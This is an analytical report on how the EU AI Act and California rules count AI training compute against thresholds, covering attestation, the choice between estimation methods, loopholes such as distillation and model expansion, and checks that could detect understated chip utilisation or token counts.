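Attestation is meant to make records trustworthy even when the developer owns the machines. A chip uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a report about its own state, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

NVIDIA's chips can already do this, but their reports contain much less than a compute audit needs. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the system, a report establishes that the chip is genuine and identifies its firmware and driver versions. For the example run, 10,000 such reports could confirm the number and type of chips, but not the number of operations.

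The technology is part of confidential computing, which protects data and code from the owner of the machine while they are in use. When Ansari assessed it in April 2026, a main objection was that it did not support jobs running on several AI chips at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) weakens that objection by describing systems with several chips and encrypted links between them, in which attestation also covers the software loaded at launch. If a verifier had approved a program that counted operations, attestation could in principle show that this program was running. But these systems are much smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips, and Heim and colleagues describe the use of confidential computing to audit training workloads as relatively unexplored.

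A meter on the chip would be more direct. NVIDIA's H100 has counters that record the operations it performs, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest owner because NVIDIA designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. According to Ansari, no working prototype of a secure meter exists. He cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari also says more research is needed on proof-of-training, in which a developer saves copies of the model during training and an inspector reruns selected parts of the training to check that they turn one copy into the next.

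Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. It also describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres, such as power meters that detect tampering and sign their readings. These would give a verifier more trustworthy electricity data, but would not reveal what the chips were calculating.

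Monitoring the network might reveal underreported training compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident devices that record random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips, which a verifier could compare with the developer's declared code. Confidential computing makes this comparison harder because it encrypts traffic between chips. A data centre that used both would need an agreed way to decrypt the samples without exposing the model.

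## Choosing the estimation method that gives the lower figure

A developer can report a figure below a threshold without falsifying any record if the rules let it choose its estimation method, as the European rules do, and one method gives a lower result. The developer of the example run gets 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from the parameter-based formula and 1.04 × 10^25 from the hardware-based one. The lower figure is only 13% below the higher, but it is under the threshold, so a developer that relies on it does not notify the Commission.

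### The Commission's instructions

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what developers should estimate and how. To check whether a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, a developer adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributed to updating its parameters. Most of the compute that the Commission lets developers leave out comes from whole activities, such as testing a finished model, but one exclusion, "recomputation of activations to save memory", affects the choice of method. Activations are intermediate results that training software often discards and calculates again.

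Developers may use any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The annex describes two methods. In the hardware-based approach, the developer uses the hardware-based formula, applying it separately to each period if the number of chips changed. In the architecture-based approach, the developer multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. The Commission accepts the parameter-based formula as a shortcut for some large dense language models. Both approaches count all operations equally, whatever number format the chips used.

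A developer whose estimate meets the threshold should give the Commission the figure, to two significant digits, and describe how it made the estimate. Even when the estimate is below the threshold, the Commission expects the developer to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. They date from 18 July 2025, and the Commission's page for them listed no revision as of May 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a misprint.

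The European Commission (2025) had considered a tighter tolerance in its consultation draft of April 2025, which presumed an approximation to be valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. In the draft, the Commission also calculated the compute of one small model by both methods and got 1.98 × 10^22 and 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 6% apart. The final annex gives estimates for eight models, each calculated by only one method.

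### Why the methods disagree

Recomputing activations can account for a large gap. Two of the formula's six operations per parameter go into making the prediction. If the software discards all its activations, it has to make every prediction twice, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter, a third more than the formula counts. That would bring the example run to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Discarding only some activations adds fewer operations.

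The formula also omits attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the same text. Longer texts require more of these operations. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and did only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. For that model, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 when attention is included. The same proportional increase would raise the parameter-based figure for the example run to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues advise developers to use a more detailed formula if they train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

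The European Commission's safeguard against this error is too easy to pass. A footnote counts a model as large enough for the shortcut if its number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. The example model has 100 billion parameters, so it would pass with any input much shorter than 1.2 trillion tokens, which includes every input used in practice. The Commission probably meant to use the width of the model's layers, which is in the thousands, instead of the number of parameters.

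Crashes add operations too, because training restarts from the last saved copy of the model and the chips repeat the work done since. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues give, the example cluster would fail about 144 times in 30 days. If each failure erased ten minutes of training, the chips would spend 24 hours, or 3.3% of the month, repeating steps. The Commission doesn't mention repeated steps in the annex. A developer could argue that the steps lost in a crash don't count, because the crash wiped out their effect on the model. A regulator could reply that those steps still updated the model's parameters.

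The gap between the two figures for the example run could therefore break down like this:

| Operations included | Running total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Parameter-based formula | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Plus attention, in the same proportion as for Llama 3.1 405B | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Plus steps repeated after crashes | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Plus recomputed activations | 1.04 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, the run crosses the threshold only if the developer counts recomputed activations, and the Commission lets it leave those out. The developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 would correctly place the run below the threshold, although its figure omits attention and repeated steps, which make up about a tenth of the total. But if each failure had wasted 12 minutes instead of ten, the total without recomputed activations would already be slightly above 10^25. To determine whether the run crossed the threshold, a verifier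 would need the job logs and the software settings that control recomputation.

The number format can cause larger discrepancies, though usually because someone has misapplied a formula. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Suppose the example cluster had used the 8-bit format for half the month, at the same 40% utilisation. It would have performed 1.56 × 10^25 operations, but a developer that applied the 16-bit peak rate to the whole month would report 1.04 × 10^25. In the April draft, the European Commission told developers to average the peak rates when the same chips used different formats. The final annex mentions averaging only for different types of chip, but the lower figure would still be wrong because all operations count equally.

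The formula is easiest to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which have two parameter counts. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the 37 billion active parameters, which are those that process each token, and 6.0 × 10^25 with all 671 billion. The lower figure is correct, so a verifier who used the total would wrongly accuse DeepSeek of hiding 94% of its compute. The draft formula used active parameters, but in the final annex the European Commission defines the formula by total parameters and restricts it to dense models. Developers of mixture-of-experts models must therefore count the operations per pass some other way. The formula can also overstate compute when a developer freezes part of a model during training, since frozen parameters need about four operations per token instead of six.

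One proposed adjustment would produce a very low figure. Some experimental models store their parameters in about one bit each, which lets chips replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which would give 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a run the size of the example. But they derived 0.16 from energy savings, and the law's measure is the number of operations. Multiplications make up about half the operations in the formula, so removing all of them would only halve the total.

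### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission defines the margin as 30% "of the reported estimate". If a developer reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, its estimate is accurate enough as long as the true amount lies between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. More generally, the true amount can be up to 1.3 times the report. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 is therefore compatible with a model that has crossed the threshold, and a run of up to 1.3 × 10^25 could escape notification this way. (The limit would be 1.4 × 10^25 if the margin were 30% of the true amount.)

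The margin also works in the other direction, so a developer could report as much as 1.4 × 10^25 when the true amount is below the threshold. That developer can correct its estimate and has a strong incentive to do so, but nobody has the same incentive to correct an estimate that is too low.

The notification provisions contain no special rule for estimates just below 10^25. The Commission expects the developer to monitor its actual and expected compute closely, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and to notify if the total reaches the threshold. This helps when the developer is uncertain about the future, such as how long the run will last, but it doesn't resolve uncertainty about the estimation method if the developer keeps using the same formula.

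The wording limits what a developer can excuse as error, since the estimate has to be accurate in its best judgement. If the developer's logs show that 1.04 × 10^25 operations count under the guidelines, it can't subtract 13% and rely on the margin, because it knows the result is wrong.

The Commission says a developer may also have to notify it before a crossing is certain, when the developer can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the true amount is equally likely to be anywhere within the margin, the chance that it exceeds 10^25 is 8% for an estimate of 8.0 × 10^24, 31% for 9.0 × 10^24 and 48% for 9.9 × 10^24. An even chance is arguably enough to make a crossing reasonably likely, but the Commission has not said what probability is required. In some cases it doesn't need to decide, because it can designate a model whose capabilities match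 those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute.

### Agreement between methods as a check

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that gives only their own views, Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. Erben and colleagues argue that underreporting becomes harder as more methods have to agree, but their tenfold test for non-compliance would miss a choice of method that changes the figure by 13%. For routine use, they recommend the simple formula, with a more detailed calculation when the hardware-based figure differs from it significantly.

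Agreement between the two figures proves little if the developer calculated one from the other, which can easily happen by accident because engineers often work out utilisation from training speed. In the example run, each chip processes about 579 tokens per second. At 6 × 10^11 operations per token, that is 3.47 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 34.7% of the chip's peak. With this utilisation, the hardware-based formula gives exactly 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The number of chips, the hours and the peak rate cancel out, leaving six times parameters times tokens, so the developer has reported the same estimate twice.

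The European Commission asks for the average "percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip) but does not define it in the annex, so a developer could use either 34.7% or 40%. To check the reported compute independently, a verifier would need a utilisation figure measured on the chips and a statement of which repeated operations it includes.

### Rules that would limit the choice

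There is a good case for letting developers choose the method, because some lack the inputs for one of them. The parameter-based formula works before training begins, when the developer has a design and a data plan but no logs. But it fails for some image models, which use the same parameters many times on different parts of a picture. The hardware-based approach captures unusual training procedures without modelling them. However, Erben and colleagues point out that it cannot cover work done on machines the developer has no access to, such as those that run another company's closed model. The Commission also lacked some inputs for its own examples. It calculated compute for two of the eight models from chip-hours, and assumed 50% utilisation for both. A developer that had to report results from both methods might make a similar guess, and the second figure would then look more reliable than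 it was.

Regulators could require developers to use both methods, or to explain why they lack the inputs for one. For the example run, the Commission would see 9.0 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 and could ask about the difference. It would still need a rule for which figure determines whether a model crosses the threshold. It would also need reports from developers below the threshold, who currently submit nothing. If the duty to report began at 7.7 × 10^24, the bottom of the ambiguous range, the Commission would receive some reports about models that never crossed the threshold, but this seems a modest burden because developers should be making the calculation anyway.

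Another option is to fix the method in advance, so that a developer cannot calculate both figures at the end and report the lower one. The Commission already expects an estimate before the main training run, and recording the method then would take little extra work. But a developer can often predict which figure will be lower. For a dense model, it will usually be the parameter-based one, because that formula leaves out attention and repeated operations. Fixing the method would be more useful for catching a developer that switched methods between models.

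If developers had to report the higher figure, they would gain nothing by choosing between methods, and the example run would count as having crossed the threshold. But this rule would also undo the exclusion for recomputed activations. If two developers trained the same model on the same data, the one whose chips had less memory might have to recompute activations and report up to a third more compute for an equally capable model. A regulator could avoid this by excluding recomputation from both figures before comparing them, but developers would then have to measure how much they recomputed.

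Keeping working papers is the least burdensome remedy, and the European Commission already expects developers to do it. A verifier can also use the papers to see why a developer chose its method. If a file written before the training run explains the choice of the parameter-based formula, that suggests good faith. If the papers show that the developer used the hardware-based formula until the result passed 10^25 FLOP and then switched, the developer will have to explain why.

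However, the AI Office sees technical documentation only if it asks for it, and some developers don't have to keep any. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. An estimate below 10^25 FLOP can therefore also exempt the developer of an open-source model from keeping the documentation that the AI Office would use to check that estimate.

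## Keeping compute outside the legal count

A developer can choose a suitable formula, apply it honestly and still report a total below a compute threshold, because the law leaves out some of the computation behind a model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how far a developer could reduce its counted compute through fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and heavier use of inference. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force, before the European guidelines and the current American state laws. Most of their numbers came from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, so their estimates are early and rough.

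### Where the law draws the line

The European Commission's general rule, that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, extends to training after release, because the guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as work on the same model. But developers may leave out the compute they used to:

- train a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another
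- train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- run experiments that help only by teaching the staff something

These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. A developer could therefore have two correct figures for one model, and a verifier needs to know which one it is checking.

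California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 closes that gap, but Orrick's summary of its definition doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models or inference.

| Route | Early estimate | European total | Main evidence |
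|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Matters from about 15% of the original compute | Includes it if the same developer does it | Job logs and saved copies of the model |
| Distillation | Up to 10 times less compute | Leaves out the teacher's training | Lineage records and logs of the teacher's outputs |
| Expansion | 20–76% less compute | Includes both stages | First saved copy of the larger model |
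| Synthetic data | None | Includes it unless the data is public | Generation logs |
| Inference | 100 to 1,000 times more replaces about 100 times the training | Leaves it out | Logs of customers' requests |

Lineage records show which earlier models and datasets went into a new model.

### Later fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Fine-tuning has usually added little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of it, for Llama 3.1 405B, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a rule to separate this kind of routine work from retraining under another name. Using a published formula that links compute to prediction error, they calculated how much extra compute would cut the error by 2%, about twice its random variation:

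0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The result is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. They proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning only above that level.

This calculation treats fine-tuning as extra pre-training, but newer evidence suggests that some fine-tuning improves capability much more for the same compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model with additional training in reasoning. That training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, rose from 48% to 77%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, and Epoch AI is guessing that o1 was based on GPT-4o. Even so, a 15% cut-off could miss a large jump in capability.

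The European rules have no such cut-off for a developer's own fine-tuning. If the developer of the example run starts from 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning that adds only 11%, or 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, brings the total to the threshold.

A different rule applies when another company does the fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

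This leaves a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. Suppose an independent company takes the example model, trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with another 2.0 × 10^24. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the fine-tuning took only 22% as much compute as the original training. The company is below the one-third threshold and the original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, so neither has a clear duty to notify. For this model, the gap covers fine-tuning that uses between 1.0 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Above that, the company becomes the provider and has to add the original training compute to its own total.

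The AI Office might still be able to act within the gap, since *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the one-third rule as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. If the original developer had commissioned the fine-tuning, all of its compute would count towards that developer's total. A verifier would therefore want the contract between the two companies, evidence of who controlled the weights, and the fine-tuning logs.

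### Distillation from another model

Distillation usually pairs a small student model with a larger teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos group it with two similar techniques from reinforcement learning and put the reduction in compute at up to about tenfold. They cite one student, TinyBERT, that was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and another that matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. But a student a tenth of its teacher's size isn't necessarily as capable. In the only comparison they plot at equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction, so tenfold is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical result.

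Epoch AI finds that distillation is becoming standard practice among leading developers. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger "teacher" model, Behemoth. Epoch AI says that current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

The European guidelines may be stricter than that. They exclude the compute used to train the teacher, but they don't mention the compute used to run it on the student's data. Running the teacher contributes to the student's capabilities, so that compute seems to count under the general rule, and Erben and colleagues would include it.

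At two operations per parameter for each token, a teacher with a trillion parameters would use 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to process all 15 trillion tokens of the example run, more than three times the compute used to train the student. Even a teacher with 34 billion parameters would take the total above 10^25 FLOP. If this work counts, a developer can stay below the threshold only by using a small teacher or by having a large one process a small part of the data.

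Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer uses to train a student but never releases. The AI Act's duties apply to models placed on the market, so the developer could report the student truthfully and say nothing about the teacher. However, the European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. Training a student for sale arguably fits that description, but the Commission hasn't said so. The teacher would be harder to keep outside New York's law because that law applies from the start of training.

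Lineage records should identify the teacher, and the developer's cluster should have logs of it running. There may also be public evidence. According to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, the training data summary that European law requires must identify any models that generated synthetic data for training. An undeclared model in that summary would be a good lead. But in distillation the student often learns from the teacher's internal scores for each possible next token, rather than from finished text, and a developer might argue that these scores aren't synthetic data.

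### Expansion of an existing model

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters, so the larger model starts with part of its training already done. Pistillo and Villalobos took their range of 20–76% from several papers on this technique. One method saved 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, a small language model. The 76% comes from an image model, DeiT-B, and the largest saving they list for a language model is about 60%. All three models had well under a billion parameters, so the range may not hold for a model as large as the one in the example.

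The European guidelines count both stages. If a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and then expands it with another 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone. SB 53 probably counts both too, since it is hard to argue that expanding a model isn't a material modification.

A developer could understate its training compute by training a small model, copying parameters from it into a larger one, and reporting only the compute used to train the larger model. The first saved copy of the larger model should reveal this, because it contains parameters from the smaller one. An outsider with both finished models could look for similarities, but further training would have altered the copied parameters.

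Expansion can also take less compute than training from scratch, which lowers even a correct total. If the estimated savings applied at this scale, an expanded model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match one trained from scratch with 1.25 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the European threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

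Counting the compute of every ancestor model can overstate the capability of a merged model. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two separately trained models adds their compute together without a proportional gain in capability. Under the European rules, merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

### Synthetic data

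Generating synthetic data can use a lot of compute before the main training run starts. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, which relies heavily on synthetic data and which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. The same share of the example run would be 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which would raise the lower estimate to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count all 100. The final dataset contains only the ten, so a verifier who relied on it would underestimate the generation compute by a factor of ten. The generation logs should also include the 90 discarded samples.

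Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, because the model learns from its own attempts, and producing them can take far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during training and only about 10^11 to learn from it. The European total should include the compute used to produce the attempts. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, but it is unclear from the summary of its definition whether that includes producing the attempts. Counting them could change the figure by a factor of hundreds.

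The exclusion for public data is harder to defend. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the web, but not for data the developer generated itself, since it knows the source and can keep generation logs. On a plain reading, a developer that publishes its synthetic data can leave the generation compute out of its total. Publication would also give rivals the data, which should discourage most developers. A verifier could compare the publication date with the generation logs and the date of the compute estimate.

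Models can contribute to training data in less obvious ways. Epoch AI mentions that some models filter or expand existing data, and that Kimi K2's developer used models to build practice environments, including the tasks, tools and scoring rules. This work seems to fall under the European general rule, but it could be easy to miss in the logs because it looks like ordinary inference.

### More compute at inference

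Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it responds (inference compute). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase in inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

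These estimates come from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and a colleague. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate them with experiments in which a model produced many answers and the researchers kept the best. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times more inference had the same effect as over 100 times more training. On a mathematics benchmark, producing ten times more answers was equivalent to about five times more training. This approach depends on recognising good answers, which is easier for testable code than for most other questions.

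More recent models combine this route with fine-tuning, since reasoning training teaches a model to use longer thinking. Epoch AI also shows that o3, a later OpenAI model, performed substantially better when it could use tools, with no extra training compute. A threshold based on the model alone doesn't account for either effect.

The European and American totals leave out compute used to answer customers, so no record will contradict the developer's training figure. Logs of customers' requests would record how many tokens or attempts the developer used for each answer. The AI Office may be able to obtain these logs for some products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the office now supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and can demand information and conduct inspections.

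Cost limits how far a developer can take this approach. The example model uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it used 1,000 times as much per answer, 45 million answers would take as much compute as the whole training run. That much compute per answer would be expensive for a popular chatbot but affordable for a system that works on a few difficult problems.

### Should a threshold encourage developers to use less compute?

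Developers could argue that a threshold should encourage them to use less compute, which saves money and electricity, and that a rule adjusting for these savings would penalise good engineering. This argument is a reasonable defence of model expansion, which can reduce the total compute used. It is much weaker for distillation from an uncounted teacher, because training both models takes more compute than training the student alone, and the teacher's share is left out of the legal total.

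Even a real reduction in training compute may leave the risk unchanged. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that the threshold encourages developers to fit their models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". If two models can do the same things, the one trained with less compute probably needs just as much scrutiny.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as training methods improve. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower it to 10^24 in Europe for distilled and other reused models. Erben and colleagues would raise it to 10^26 for all models, because they want it to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced. They note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models, so the most capable models should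 usually stay above the threshold.

The AI Act is closer to the second view, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A low-compute copy of an old model is therefore not its main target. But a model distilled from the best current teacher might match the most advanced models while staying under 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would then have to designate it based on its capabilities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note prioritized reviewing the compute threshold this year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria may matter more for a distilled model, because a new threshold would still leave its teacher's training compute out of the total.

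## Understating chip utilisation and token counts

A developer can use a correct formula, count every stage of the work and still underreport compute if one of the inputs is false. Other companies hold records of how many chips were used and for how long, and anyone with the finished model can count its parameters. Utilisation and the number of training tokens come mostly from the developer's own logs, so they are easier to understate.

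If the developer of the example run reports 25% utilisation instead of 40%, the hardware-based figure falls from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to about 6.5 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. Understating utilisation by the same proportion would bring the reported figure for any run under 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP below the threshold.

If the developer changes nothing else, the reported figures are inconsistent. Training 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 operations before any repeats, so the chips cannot have performed only 6.5 × 10^24. To make the two formulas agree, the developer would also have to understate the token count, reporting about 10.8 trillion.

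| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10.8 trillion |
| Hardware-based figure | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Parameter-based figure | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Tokens per second for each chip | 579 | 417 |

The exact agreement between the two figures is a reason to check further. It implies that the chips repeated no calculations, which the software settings and crash records could disprove. But the developer may simply have calculated one figure from the other, as an honest developer might.

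Some checks on these inputs are much more sensitive than others. The false report lowers the hardware-based figure by 37.5%. The following are rough estimates of what each check would detect in a run like the example.

| Check | Smallest understatement it would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Step counts and data-loading records | Under 1%, if the logs are genuine |
| Re-running parts of the training record | Under 1% in principle, but unproven at this scale |
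| Comparing the two formulas | 13% if only utilisation is false, no limit if both inputs are |
| Activity counters on the chips | 25%, or less if the verifier knows the software settings |
| Speed test of the developer's code | 30%, or less with restart records |
| Electricity | 40%, and more if the developer disguises the workload |
| Published utilisation for similar hardware | 45% |
| Benchmark performance | More than half |

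### Steps, data and saved copies

Developers train a model in steps, one for each batch of text, so the number of steps multiplied by the batch size gives the number of tokens. If the example run used batches of 15 million tokens, it took a million steps, one every 2.6 seconds. At the same batch size, the reported 10.8 trillion tokens would take only 720,000 steps, one every 3.6 seconds. Step numbers usually appear in the names of saved copies of the model, in graphs of its progress and in the schedule that sets the size of each adjustment.

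Engineers need these records to recover from crashes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 chips. Each saved copy of the model recorded how many steps the data-loading software had completed, so that training could resume from the same place, and the data files recorded the source of each piece of text. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on new versions of the Swiss models, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) took the token total for each stage from a running counter. A developer that understated its tokens would have to alter many such records consistently.

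The size of the dataset is weaker evidence of how many tokens a developer trained on, because developers store data they never use and can train on the same text more than once. A storage bill might still give investigators reason to question a reported token count, since at four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes and 10.8 trillion take up 43.

### Training speed and lost time

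If a verifier re-ran the developer's code for a few hours on the same type of chip, it would measure about 579 tokens per second per chip. The false report implies 417, which is 28% fewer.

Lost time would be a credible explanation for low utilisation. Xu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's average training speed over the whole period was roughly 30% below its speed during steady training. The difference came from starting jobs, saving and loading copies of the model, and stalls before failures. Reflection AI reports that 77% of Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training went into steps that counted towards the final model. The job recovered from failures 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour, including the time to return to full speed.

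A verifier needs the restart records to test this explanation. A 28% loss in the example run is 8.4 of its 30 days, which the scheduler logs and hardware repair records should account for. If the chips were idle for much of that time, the daily electricity readings should also fall.

### What developers publish about utilisation

Published figures show that 25% utilisation is not implausible in itself. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, which leaves out repeated calculations, so the comparable figure for the example run is 34.7%. The run's chips have a peak rate close to the NVIDIA H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

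*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56% chip utilisation, one of the highest figures among recent H100 runs. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a report on models for Turkish law, gives some of the lowest. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), which provides baseline models for comparing datasets, reports utilisation between the two.

| Training | Chip | Utilisation, without repeats |
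|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% |
| *Open-sci-ref-0.02* | H100 | 32–40% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters, main stages | GH200 | 27–30% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters, main stages | GH200 | 20–33% |
| *Mecellem Models* | H100 | 19–21% |
| Beam, pre-training | GB300 | 21% at steady speed, 18% on average |
| Beam, training on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | GB300 | 8% |

For a dense model trained on H100-class chips with texts of ordinary length, sustained utilisation below about 19% would need explaining. A verifier who treated 25% utilisation as evidence of fraud would also have to suspect Reflection AI, whose other figures support its account. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active parameters imply that its chips averaged 12.8% of their peak over the whole 21.9 days. This is slightly below the 13.9% obtained by multiplying the reported 18% by the 77%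 of time that counted.

An accurate utilisation figure can still produce a false total if the developer applies it to the wrong peak speed or the wrong stage of training. *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate that H100s can reach at most 794.5 trillion FLOP/s in practice. A developer that measured utilisation against the official peak, then multiplied it by this lower one, would report 20% too little compute. Utilisation also changes during training. Across the three main stages of training the larger Apertus model, speed fell from 325 to 195 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Applying the slowest stage's speed to all three would lower the estimate by about a quarter. To catch either error, a verifier needs to know which peak the developer used and the utilisation in each stage.

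The developer's own forecast is a better comparison than another company's results. Erben and colleagues recommend that a notification include the expected utilisation for each stage, based on smaller test runs. A developer that forecast 40% and reported 25% would have to explain the drop. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs $14.4 million, and running it at 25% when 40% was possible would waste $5.4 million. A loss that large should have prompted messages between engineers and managers about how to fix it.

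*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a stricter approach, in which the verifier assumes the best utilisation known from similar workloads and clusters. At 56% utilisation, the example run's chip-hours could have supplied 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to show that it used less. The resulting figure would exceed the true total for most honest developers, so it makes more sense as a reason to request logs than as a final estimate.

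### Electricity and activity counters

Electricity is a weak measure of utilisation because a chip that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on single chips of six types. With one text per batch, NVIDIA's A100 drew 189 W at only 0.4% utilisation. Its power rose by 4.49 W for each percentage point of utilisation, so a drop from 40% to 25% would reduce power by 67 W, about a fifth of the roughly 300 W it drew with the largest batches. But power predictions for the A100 were wrong by 11% on average, which is about half of that reduction.

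When Enskat and Wiesner calibrated their predictions separately for each chip, number format and batch size, the average error fell to about 1%. A verifier who could run tests on the developer's chips might detect a much smaller understatement. But Enskat and Wiesner's experiments did not include the communication between chips in a large cluster, and nobody was trying to distort the meter readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone only weakly limit how much compute a developer could hide, but that the limit is much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

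Some reported energy totals contain no information about utilisation. Xu and colleagues estimated that the logged Apertus training used 1.1 GWh by multiplying about 2 million chip-hours by an assumed 560 W per chip. The result would have been the same if the chips had worked at half the speed for the same number of hours.

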